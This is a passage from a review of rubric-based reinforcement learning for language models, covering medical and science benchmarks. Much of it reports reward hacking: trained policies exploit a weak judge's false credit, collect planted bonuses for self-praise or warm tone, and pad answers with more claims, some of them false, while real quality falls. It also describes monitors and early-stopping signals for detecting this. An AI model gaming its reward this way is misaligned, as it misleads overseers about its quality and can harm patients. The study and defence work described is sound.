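| Answer | Score | Distance from average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urges urgent assessment and names warning signs | 0.83 | +0.38 | +1.25 |
| Only urges urgent assessment | 0.56 | +0.10 | +0.32 |
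| Urges assessment and names warning signs, but calls the pain harmless | 0.44 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Refuses to help | 0 | −0.46 | −1.53 |

The training software then makes each answer's tokens more or less probable in proportion to that answer's advantage. The first answer's adjustment is about four times as strong as the second's. In the third answer, the good advice and the false reassurance get the same tiny adjustment.

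That tiny push depends on the rest of the group. If the policy had written a second refusal instead of the first answer, the average score would have been lower. The answer with the false reassurance would then have had an advantage of +0.77, and training would have made it more common. GRPO reinforces the highest-scoring answers in a group, even if those answers are dangerous.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the differences between scores. Scores of 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83 produce the same advantages as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so a small error by the judge can change the policy as much as a real difference in quality. Some developers leave the division out. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) does so to let the size of a reward affect the update.

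*InfiMed-ORBIT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) skips any group of answers that all score the same, because the policy can't learn anything from them. An exact check gives every answer the same score when the policy fails a hard problem on every attempt. A rubric with ten criteria usually gives the failed attempts different scores, which is one practical reason to use rubrics on difficult tasks.

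Two limits keep the policy from changing too quickly. One is a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the policy before training. The other, clipping, caps the credit for changing a token's probability in one round. Li and colleagues switched off the penalty and used a variant of GRPO that gives no further credit for raising a token's probability above 1.28 times its old value or lowering it below 0.8 times that value.

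### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI ran an early test of this method in 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. They collected 20,166 medical and 20,625 science prompts from existing datasets. OpenAI models used a reference answer to write a rubric for each prompt, averaging 7.5 criteria. One prompt is about how much bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is to start with about 150. A response earns 5 points for stating that starting dose and 4 for explaining why doctors correct the acidity only partly at first.

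The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the policy's sixteen answers to each prompt. For comparison, Gunjal and colleagues trained the same policy with several other rewards. In the simplest, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In another, it rated each answer against the reference answer. A third used the same four general criteria, such as conciseness, for every prompt.

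The best version gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall mark. The policy trained this way scored up to 31% higher than the plain-rating policy on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so if the plain-rating policy answered 38% of the GPQA-Diamond questions correctly, a 7% gain would be about five more correct answers. The four general criteria worked worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

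In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues separated the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Plain rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
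| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

Adding either a rubric or a reference answer to the plain rating raised the score by about 8 points, and adding both raised it by 12. Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric method as significantly better than rating against a reference, but the difference in the table is only 0.3 points. Model-written rubrics did as well as physicians' rubrics, even though physicians had written the test's criteria, which should have favoured the physicians' rubrics.

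Differences of a point or so mean little here, since what appears to be the same setting scored 35.9% in this comparison and 37.2% in another. In the second, removing the weights raised the score to 38.8%, removing the criteria for common mistakes left it at 37.2%, and using only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. So the rubric's coverage mattered more than its weights.

### Later medical runs

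Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter chat model, and tested it on HealthBench-Hard, 1,000 cases that OpenAI selected to challenge strong models. A model wrote the training rubrics, using physicians' criteria from HealthBench's other 4,000 cases as examples. Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 7.0 before this training, 27.5 after about 2,000 conversations and 37.3 after 28,000.

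Li and colleagues started from Qwen3-14B-Base, which had learned to predict text but not to chat. Rubric training raised its HealthBench score from 22.8 to 66.2. When they trained the model to imitate 30,000 high-scoring GPT-5.1 answers before rubric training, the final score was 69.3. Alibaba's chat version of the same model scores 46.7, so much of the rise from 22.8 probably comes from learning to answer as an assistant.

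Yang and colleagues trained policies with their 29 general criteria, adding a point for each good criterion an answer met and subtracting one for each bad one. They then tested the policies with physicians' criteria. On questions like those used in training, these policies did about as well as policies trained on the physicians' criteria. The policies trained on the general criteria also beat those trained with simpler rewards on HealthBench-Hard and on a Chinese medical test with a different kind of criteria. Choosing only the relevant criteria for each question made a large difference. On HealthBench's health-data tasks, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.345 with the relevant criteria and 0.051 with all 29. Yang and colleagues trained each version only once, so they cannot say how much results vary between runs.

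### What developers report

DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it trains on rubrics for tasks that are hard to check. Instead of using a reward model trained on human ratings, it has a model read and judge each answer. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, the policy itself does the judging. DeepSeek argues that this applies the policy's reasoning ability to the scoring and makes the scores more robust. But a policy that judges its own answers will probably miss the kinds of errors it tends to make. Wang and colleagues found that their 4-billion-parameter policy improved less when it judged itself than when a larger model judged it.

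Agnihotri and Kapoor report that Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, also uses rubrics. Kimi K2 compares pairs of its own answers against a rubric, and for Kimi K3 a judge writes a rubric and then ranks the answers in a tournament. They found no report from these developers on whether the judges' scores are calibrated, meaning that answers scored 0.8 turn out to be good about 80% of the time. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) adds Qwen3 and Z.ai's GLM-5. It says that Z.ai set criteria such as creativity and consistency over long conversations, but that developers often document these practices only in part. All four developers are Chinese companies that publish technical reports with their models, so the list partly reflects which companies publish.

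### Do the gains reflect competence?

Multiple-choice tests provide evidence from outside the rubric, because a computer can check the answers exactly. Li and colleagues' science training raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score on GPQA-Diamond from 38.8% to 58.5%. Alibaba's chat version, which is a fairer comparison, scores 51.1%. The 7.4-point gap is about 15 questions, which is hard to explain as better presentation.

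However, the science rubrics often contain the correct answer. In one of Gunjal and colleagues' examples, the question is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and the rubric gives 5 points for saying ethanol, so the judge is doing something close to an exact check. Li and colleagues drew part of their science material from the same collection. Their result shows that rubrics based on known answers can teach a model science, but it is weaker evidence about questions with no reliable reference answer, where developers most need rubrics.

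Gains on HealthBench are weaker evidence of competence because the test resembles the training. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to train the policies and to score them on HealthBench, so any bias in that judge could raise both the training and test scores. Wang and colleagues guarded against this by training with a Qwen judge and using GPT-4.1 for the final test, but they modelled their training rubrics on HealthBench's criteria. The Chinese test in Yang and colleagues' study is less like the training material, though a model judge still checks answers against a list.

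The comparison with GPT-5 suggests how much results on the two kinds of test can differ. Li and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model scores 69.3 on HealthBench against GPT-5's 67.2, but 58.5% on GPQA-Diamond against GPT-5's 85.7%. The tests cover different subjects, and Li and colleagues trained separately for each, so the contrast is inexact. Still, it would be surprising if a model so far behind in science had really overtaken GPT-5 in medicine.

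Wang and colleagues' training improved the completeness of answers much more than their accuracy, two qualities that HealthBench scores separately. After training on 28,000 conversations, the score for completeness rose from 0.8 to 48.9 and the score for accuracy from 24.1 to 38.1. Communication quality fell from 57.5 to 42.1, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the safety requirements in their rubrics. More complete answers can still be better medicine, for example when they tell a patient with chest pain to go to hospital. The score on conversations that may call for emergency care rose from 9.3 to 51.6.

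The policy may partly be learning what to mention. Yang and colleagues put their criteria into the prompts of GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4.1, which raised the models' scores without any training. These models already had the knowledge and left it out. Wang and colleagues argue that training does more than this. The best of 40 answers from their untrained model typically scored about 0.65, compared with more than 0.85 for the trained model. But a judge scored both models with the same rubrics, and a model's rubric score can rise while its advice gets worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that several physicians had approved, after training on other rubrics.

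### Gains from random rewards

Another problem is that reinforcement learning can improve a model even when the reward carries no information. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model for mathematics, with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, almost three quarters of the 29.1-point gain from rewards that reflected correct answers.

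Shao and colleagues suggested that clipping, the cap on each update, was responsible. Coin-toss rewards should push good and bad answers equally, but clipping can slightly favour what the policy already does most often. For this Qwen model, that was reasoning in the style of computer code, which suits mathematics. Two other model families, Llama and OLMo2, improved little or got worse with coin-toss rewards. The Qwen model's gains also largely disappeared on the 2025 edition of AIME, a school mathematics competition held after the model came out.

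Other researchers suspected that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. On a test the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) therefore proposes that random rewards lead the model to retrieve memorised answers instead of reasoning. If so, much of the gain on MATH-500 is not evidence of mathematical ability.

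*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this for its own experiments, whose training problems did not come from the datasets listed for the Qwen model. It acknowledges that the Qwen developers reported possible overlap in the MATH data. The paper argues that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied the policy's answers are.

More recent evidence suggests that memorised test answers are unlikely to explain every case. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with coin-toss rewards on prompts whose maths questions had been replaced by random tokens, leaving only the instruction to solve a problem and give a final number. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The model cannot have learned mathematics from this training, so the training must have brought out an ability it already had. Part of the rise may come from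 learning to give the answer in the requested format. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B, the model Gunjal and colleagues used, and in a Llama model.

All the medical runs here trained Qwen models, so some of the rise from the untrained score to the final score may come from training itself and not from the rubric. Comparing different rewards on the same policy is a safer way to judge their effect. Gunjal and colleagues did not test a random reward, but random effects alone are unlikely to explain the gap between 23.9% with a plain rating and 35.9% with a rubric, since both policies went through the same training. When Wang and colleagues changed only the judge, the final score ranged from 13.6 to 17.9, against 7.2 before training. In Li and colleagues' results, the last 5 points, gained as the rubrics improved, are easier to credit to the rubrics than the first 38.

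Agnihotri and Kapoor ran the missing control in mathematics, where they could check the results exactly. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, changing only the reward between runs. Random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 0.65 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Rewards from a judge that never saw the correct answers raised it by 4.65 points, from 72.2% to 76.8%, and training on the correct answers raised it to 76.9%. This is good evidence that training on a judge's opinion can build real skill, though the judge was a product of the researchers' own company and they tested only one small model.

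The judge did less well on problems that the policy usually failed. When trained only on those problems, the policy reached 74.1% when the judge supplied the reward and 75.3% when the correct answers did, a difference that could be chance. But the judge had become overconfident. On average it gave answers a 28% probability of being right, when only 17% were. Agnihotri and Kapoor could measure that error only because the math problems had known answers.

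## How training raises the score without raising quality

On open-ended work, the reward can rise because the answers are improving or because the policy is getting better at exploiting the judge's weaknesses. To tell which, researchers need a separate measure of quality that isn't used in training.

### A curve that rises and then falls

Early measurements of this effect used reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive. They called its scores the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned to imitate its choices. The researchers then trained a policy on a small model's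 scores and tracked the gold reward. The small model's score kept climbing, but the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. Overoptimisation means training past the point where raising the reward stops improving quality.

One formula fitted the gold reward during reinforcement learning:

gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the distance that training has moved the policy from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. The gold reward is zero at the start, α sets how much quality the policy gains per unit of distance early on, and β sets how fast that gain shrinks as the distance grows. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the formula gives:

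| Distance from the starting policy | Gold reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 1.36 (the peak) |
| 5 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.51 |

For any positive α and β, the policy falls back to its starting quality at about 2.7 times the distance at which quality peaks, and beyond that it is worse than before training. The small model's score doesn't reveal the decline because it is still rising. The formula breaks down very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep gain.

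Gao and colleagues found a similar curve when they left the policy unchanged and used the small model to pick the best of many answers. They fitted the curve to results from choosing among up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is good evidence that the curve's shape holds beyond the data it was fitted to.

Two mechanisms help explain the curve. The first is random error in the score. If that error varies as much as real quality does, an answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better. This wastes part of the training but never makes quality fall. The second mechanism, which causes most of the fall, is that the policy starts writing answers unlike any the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the reward model's training data, so the policy keeps lengthening its answers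 after extra length has stopped helping.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so training could go further before quality fell. A larger policy started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy. Penalizing that distance acted like stopping training early and did not improve the quality reached at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warned that the pattern might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

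*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how the peak depends on the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Their theory predicts that the peak grows with the square root of the logarithm of that number. In the simplest form of the theory, a 500-fold increase, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, would raise the peak by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted their main experiment almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but either way the returns shrink quickly. Aouad and colleagues picked or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy.

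These experiments with reward models share a weakness: they use a large model's scores as the "true" quality. They therefore measure how a small model's scores differ from the large model's, but not how the large model's scores differ from what people want.

### Credit for criteria that answers do not meet

A rubric judge grades against a written standard, so it could be harder to exploit than these reward models. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this at Scale AI in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy four times, once for each combination of question type (medical or science) and judge (weak or strong). The rubrics came from RubricHub, a model-written collection by Li and colleagues. They used a reference panel of stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) only to check the training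 judge.

To choose the training judges, the researchers compared several candidates' verdicts with the panel's majority verdict on the untrained policy's answers. In the table below, false credit is the share of all verdicts in which the judge passed a criterion the panel failed, and missed credit is the share in which the judge failed a criterion the panel passed.

| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | False credit, medicine | False credit, science | Missed credit, medicine | Missed credit, science |
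|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and gpt-oss-120b as the strong one. GPT-4o-mini scored 82.9% in medicine, which still leaves a lot of false credit. If a policy's answers really met 25 of 100 criteria, a judge with these error rates would correctly credit about 18 of them and wrongly credit about 10 others, so more than a third of its credits would be wrong.

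To follow this over time, the researchers checked every 25 training steps which criteria the training judge had newly credited since the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of those new credits, by weight, that all three panel judges reject. Suppose an answer to the man with chest tightness newly earns 10 points for urging urgent assessment and 5 for naming warning signs, and the whole panel rejects only the second credit. The exploitation rate for that answer is 5/15, or 33%.

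With the weak judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training reward rose sharply, while the reward calculated from the panel's verdicts improved much less and levelled off. With the strong judge, the share of wrong credits stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The stronger judge therefore removed most of the problem, though roughly a fifth of new credits were still wrong.

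The way the rate is calculated is unlikely to explain much of the rise, because the strong-judge runs used the same calculation and stayed flat. It could still contribute, since a criterion no longer counts as newly credited once answers reliably meet it, and the judge probably makes more mistakes on the harder criteria that remain. The policy's small size doesn't explain the rise either. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 percentage points. The larger policies gave better answers, but the judge's mistakes made up a similar share of their new credits. Similarly, Gao's larger policy overoptimised no less than the smaller one.

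The researchers sorted all 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds of error. The examples here apply them to the chest-tightness rubric.

| What the judge did | Share of wrong credits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gave full credit for part of a criterion | 36.0% | The criterion requires both pain at rest and breathlessness as warning signs, and the answer names only breathlessness |
| Treated something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The answer explains that a narrowed artery can cause tightness, and the judge assumes that it urges urgent assessment |
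| Accepted a related point | 29.4% | The criterion is to ask about current medicines, and the answer lists medicines that treat chest pain |

The first error violated the judge's instructions, which were to pass a criterion only if the answer met all of it. The weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the mix of errors was almost the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy produced more answers that triggered the same mistakes and did not seem to discover new tricks. GPT-5.4, a member of the panel, described why each credit was wrong, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions, so the exact shares are less reliable than the overall pattern.

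HealthBench provided a check with physician-written rubrics and a different judge, GPT-4.1. On a fixed set of 1,000 conversations, the untrained policy scored 0.214. The policy trained with the weak judge reached 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say it lost 25% of its gain, but the scores they list work out to about 19%. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450. The policy trained with the weak judge still ended well above its starting score, so the weak judge's main drawback on this test was that it produced less improvement than a better judge would have.

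The decline did not show in the training reward, which was still at or near its highest point when training ended. The researchers therefore tested a measure called the self-internalization gap, which needs no outside judge. The policy writes ten answers to each of 300 questions with the rubric in its prompt. Software then calculates how probable those answers are under the policy with and without the rubric, and the gap is the average difference per token. It shrinks as the policy learns to write the answers it would write with the rubric even when the rubric is absent.

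With the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the last stage of training. With the weak judge, it shrank only partway through, then held steady or widened. The gap was always smallest within 100 steps of the panel reward's peak, so it can signal when to stop training and takes little compute to measure. In the three weak-judge medical runs, stopping at that point gave a panel reward at most 0.13% below its true peak, while using the training reward to decide when to stop gave one 0.45% to 1.81% below. These losses are small. Stopping early avoids the decline but can't make up for what a weak judge failed to teach.

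Because these results depend on the panel, Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. Panel members had macro-F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3, where 100 would be perfect agreement. The strong training judge scored about the same, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. The panel is therefore a reasonable stand-in for experts, but these scores don't clearly show that it is better than the strong training judge. The comparison also used different rubrics and older models' answers. Each setting had only one training run, so the small late drop on HealthBench could partly be chance. Chance is a poor explanation for the difference between the weak and strong judges, which appeared in both fields.

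### Planting a bias to see what training does with it

These runs show how often the judge was wrong but not which of its preferences the policy learned to exploit, because a real judge has many overlapping biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Wang and colleagues behind *InfiMed-ORBIT*, addressed this by adding a known bias to the reward. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, one judge applied the rubric and gave each answer a clean score from 0 to 1. Another added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contained one feature the researchers had chosen. The policy trained on the total, and the researchers could see each part separately.

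The planted features were particular words, a warm tone (such as good wishes at the end), praise of the answer within the answer, and a fixed layout. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy with each feature on medical conversations from HealthBench and on general instruction-following, eight settings in all. In six of them, the policy learned to get the bonus while the clean score levelled off or fell.

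How soon this began depended on whether the feature tended to appear in good answers. The researchers measured that tendency in the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is the odds of finding the feature in a good answer divided by the odds of finding it in a poor one. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers.

| Task | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
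|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Warm tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature found in good answers spreads along with them, even before the policy gains much from the bonus itself. Six runs are too few to establish this. In the two settings without hacking, the researchers think the feature was too rare for the policy to discover. That would make sense, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen something the policy already writes now and then.

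Learning to collect the bonus usually reduced real skill. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. It scored 44.4 when trained with a bonus for particular words, 43.2 with one for a warm tone and 36.1 with one for self-praise. The first two biases removed most of the possible gain, and the third left the policy worse than before training. On a test of instruction-following, all three policies trained with a bias scored below the untrained one.

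A general test with a model judge sometimes failed to detect the damage. On Arena-Hard, which compares pairs of answers, the policy trained on instructions with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, while the one trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favors the same patterns as the training judge. If so, a developer who checks a policy with a different model judge may still miss the problem, because the two judges can share a bias.

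The study also tested whether training logs alone were enough to detect the hacking. An AI agent saw the answers, the rubrics and the total scores, but not the split between clean score and bonus. By comparing early and late answers, it placed the start of hacking in or near the right window in all six runs. Simpler monitors that examined a fixed sample of steps one at a time missed the hacking in three of the six. Planted words and self-praise leave obvious traces, so a subtler bias would probably be harder to find.

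The planted biases were also far stronger than most natural ones are likely to be, since a single phrase could earn half as much as a perfect rubric score. On the medical task, hacking began at step 133 when the bonus for particular words was 0.3 and at step 70 when it was 1, so a weak natural bias might take much longer to matter. The bonus is known exactly, but the clean score is another model's estimate of true quality. When two of the researchers checked the clean score by hand at 24 sampled steps, their scores differed from it by 0.095 on average on a scale from 0 to 1.

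### Higher rubric scores for worse answers

The self-internalization gap can't detect faults in the rubric, because it measures how close the policy has come to writing what the rubric specifies. To look for such faults in the medical run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the trained policy's answers with the untrained policy's, once with the rubric and once without it. The models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they didn't.

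In a separate count that excluded ties, the two methods gave these opposite results on 304 of 432 prompts. The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The changes were calculated from unrounded ratings.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
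| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The policy became more complete and worse at nearly everything else. All three judges agreed on this pattern. A comparison across the four main runs found that the overall rating fell after every one of them, though the strong judge reduced the damage. In medicine the rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science by 1.65 and 0.31. (The 0.95 differs slightly from the 1.02 in the table, which covers the same medical run.)

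The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. Presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format, made up 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which reward an answer for avoiding something such as a false statement or an invented detail, made up 8.6%, and the remaining 1.1% fitted neither class. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

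This imbalance is hard to avoid. A physician can list the five things a good answer should mention, but nobody can list every way an answer might be wrong, rambling or misleading. Li and colleagues also left penalties out of these rubrics. In the chest-tightness rubric, presence-based criteria account for 18 of the 25 points, ignoring minus signs. The rubric covers only one unwanted statement, that the pain is harmless, so an answer could add a page on rare causes of chest pain without losing a point.

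The trained policy's answers grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778, and they contained more factual claims, including more false ones. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher share of them. So the extra errors seem to come mainly from making more claims. One of these errors can still harm a patient, even if the rest of the answer is as accurate as before.

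The evidence that the rubric's imbalance caused the decline is only correlational, because the researchers didn't train a policy on rebalanced rubrics. The preference for the untrained policy also depends partly on the instructions given to the judges. The researchers told the judges without a rubric to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That rule is sensible for medical advice, but it penalises the kind of answer that the training produced. Developers have since tried several ways to make the reward harder to exploit.

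The decline was also milder on HealthBench's conversations, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24, factual correctness by 0.42 and conciseness by 1.38. These smaller declines are more likely due to the different questions than to the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues say the declines are consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight, but the policy never trained on those rubrics, and the judges who gave these ratings never saw them.

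Models gave all the verdicts in this comparison, so a shared preference for or against long answers would go unnoticed. Neither Mahmoud and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues measured a real outcome. If the longer answer gets the man with chest tightness to hospital and the shorter one doesn't, the rubric's verdict may be the better guide for him, despite the padding. But if the key advice is on the third page and he stops reading on the first, the judges without a rubric were right.

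## Ways to make the reward harder to exploit

The score can rise without better answers when the judge credits criteria that an answer does not meet, or when the rubric omits something that matters. A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes, and developers can use the self-internalization gap to decide when to stop training, but neither adds the missing criteria to the rubric. Researchers have tried several other remedies, most of which mainly address one of these two problems.

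### Hiding part of the rubric

With a fixed rubric, a trick that satisfies one criterion earns reward at every training step and on every question with a similar criterion. For example, the policy might open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary to get credit for "well organised". *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the Yang and colleagues behind *Health-SCORE*) makes such tricks less dependable. At each step, it removes a new random share of the criteria, usually 30% or 50%, and calculates the reward from the rest, always keeping at least three. All sixteen answers to a question lose the same criteria so that their scores stay comparable. The judge still checks the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

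On average, dropping criteria at random doesn't change the policy's target, but it does change how steadily each kind of answer earns its advantage. Suppose half the criteria are dropped at each step, and two answers each beat their group's average by 10 points when all criteria count. One gets all 10 points from a single criterion, so its lead is 10 at half of the steps and 0 at the others. The other gets 2 points from each of five criteria, so its lead is most often 4 or 6. Both leads average 5, but the second gives a much steadier training signal. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition, not an established mechanism, and it leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

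The researchers tested the method on Qwen3 policies of three sizes, with questions from RubricHub and with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, the policy answered questions from outside the training set, and both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs twenty times as much, graded the answers. They call Sonnet's score the gold score. The proxy-gold gap is the difference between the two scores, and overclaim is the credit GPT-4o-mini gives wrongly, judged by Sonnet's grades.

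Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score on HealthBench-Hard peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 points to 44. If the gold judge were only stricter by a constant amount, the scores could not move in opposite directions, but they could if its errors changed along with the answers.

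The table gives the average gold score over steps 400 to 600, after the decline had begun. ResearchQA is a test with questions and rubrics drawn from survey articles.

| Policy size | HealthBench-Hard, full rubric | 30% hidden | 50% hidden | ResearchQA, full rubric | 30% hidden | 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
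| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Peak scores were about the same with and without dropout, so the method mostly slows the decline after the peak. In the largest science run, the gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria hidden, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. Overclaim in that run, the share of criteria the training judge wrongly passed, fell from 37.3% to a still high 29.5%. In the medical run, hiding 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower gold score than using the full rubric, probably because too little of the rubric was left to describe a good answer.

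Every figure comes from a single training run except the one for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with half the criteria hidden, which scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in another, against 23.2 with the full rubric. The largest medical gain in the table therefore disappeared in the second run. The overall direction is more convincing, since eleven of the twelve dropout results beat the full rubric and the other tied with it. The gains of 6 to 7 points in the largest science runs are also bigger than the 3.1-point difference between the two medical runs.

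Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria require the same thing and each is hidden half the time, both are hidden together at only a quarter of the steps. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping criteria with similar wording and hiding each group as a unit. This added 0.8 to 2.8 points to the gold score in their reported comparisons, though in the one repeated setting, ordinary dropout scored higher in the earlier pair of runs.

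A more drastic way to avoid the judge's errors is to train without a judge. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Rezaei and colleagues show the rubric to a frozen copy of the policy and train the policy, which never sees the rubric, to match the copy's probabilities for each token. Averaged over four models, scores rose by 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as judge. GRPO with a stronger judge sometimes did better than self-distillation. Both methods train the policy to follow the rubric, so neither corrects for what the rubric omits.

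### Attacking a rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for omissions in the rubric before training begins. Their method, RubricArmor, starts from a rubric that a model wrote from the question alone. A model then tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but still fails the person who asked. For the man with chest tightness, such an answer might tell him to seek urgent assessment, name the warning signs and ask about his medicines, but also suggest that he climb the stairs a few more times to see whether the tightness returns.

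The judge confirms that this answer gets full marks. A separate call, given the answer but not the rubric, then checks that the fault is real and serious. If it is, another call makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the fault, perhaps adding a criterion that the answer advise rest until he has seen a doctor. The change is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a final review finds the other valid criteria intact. The cycle repeats for up to seven rounds and ends early after three rounds without an accepted change.

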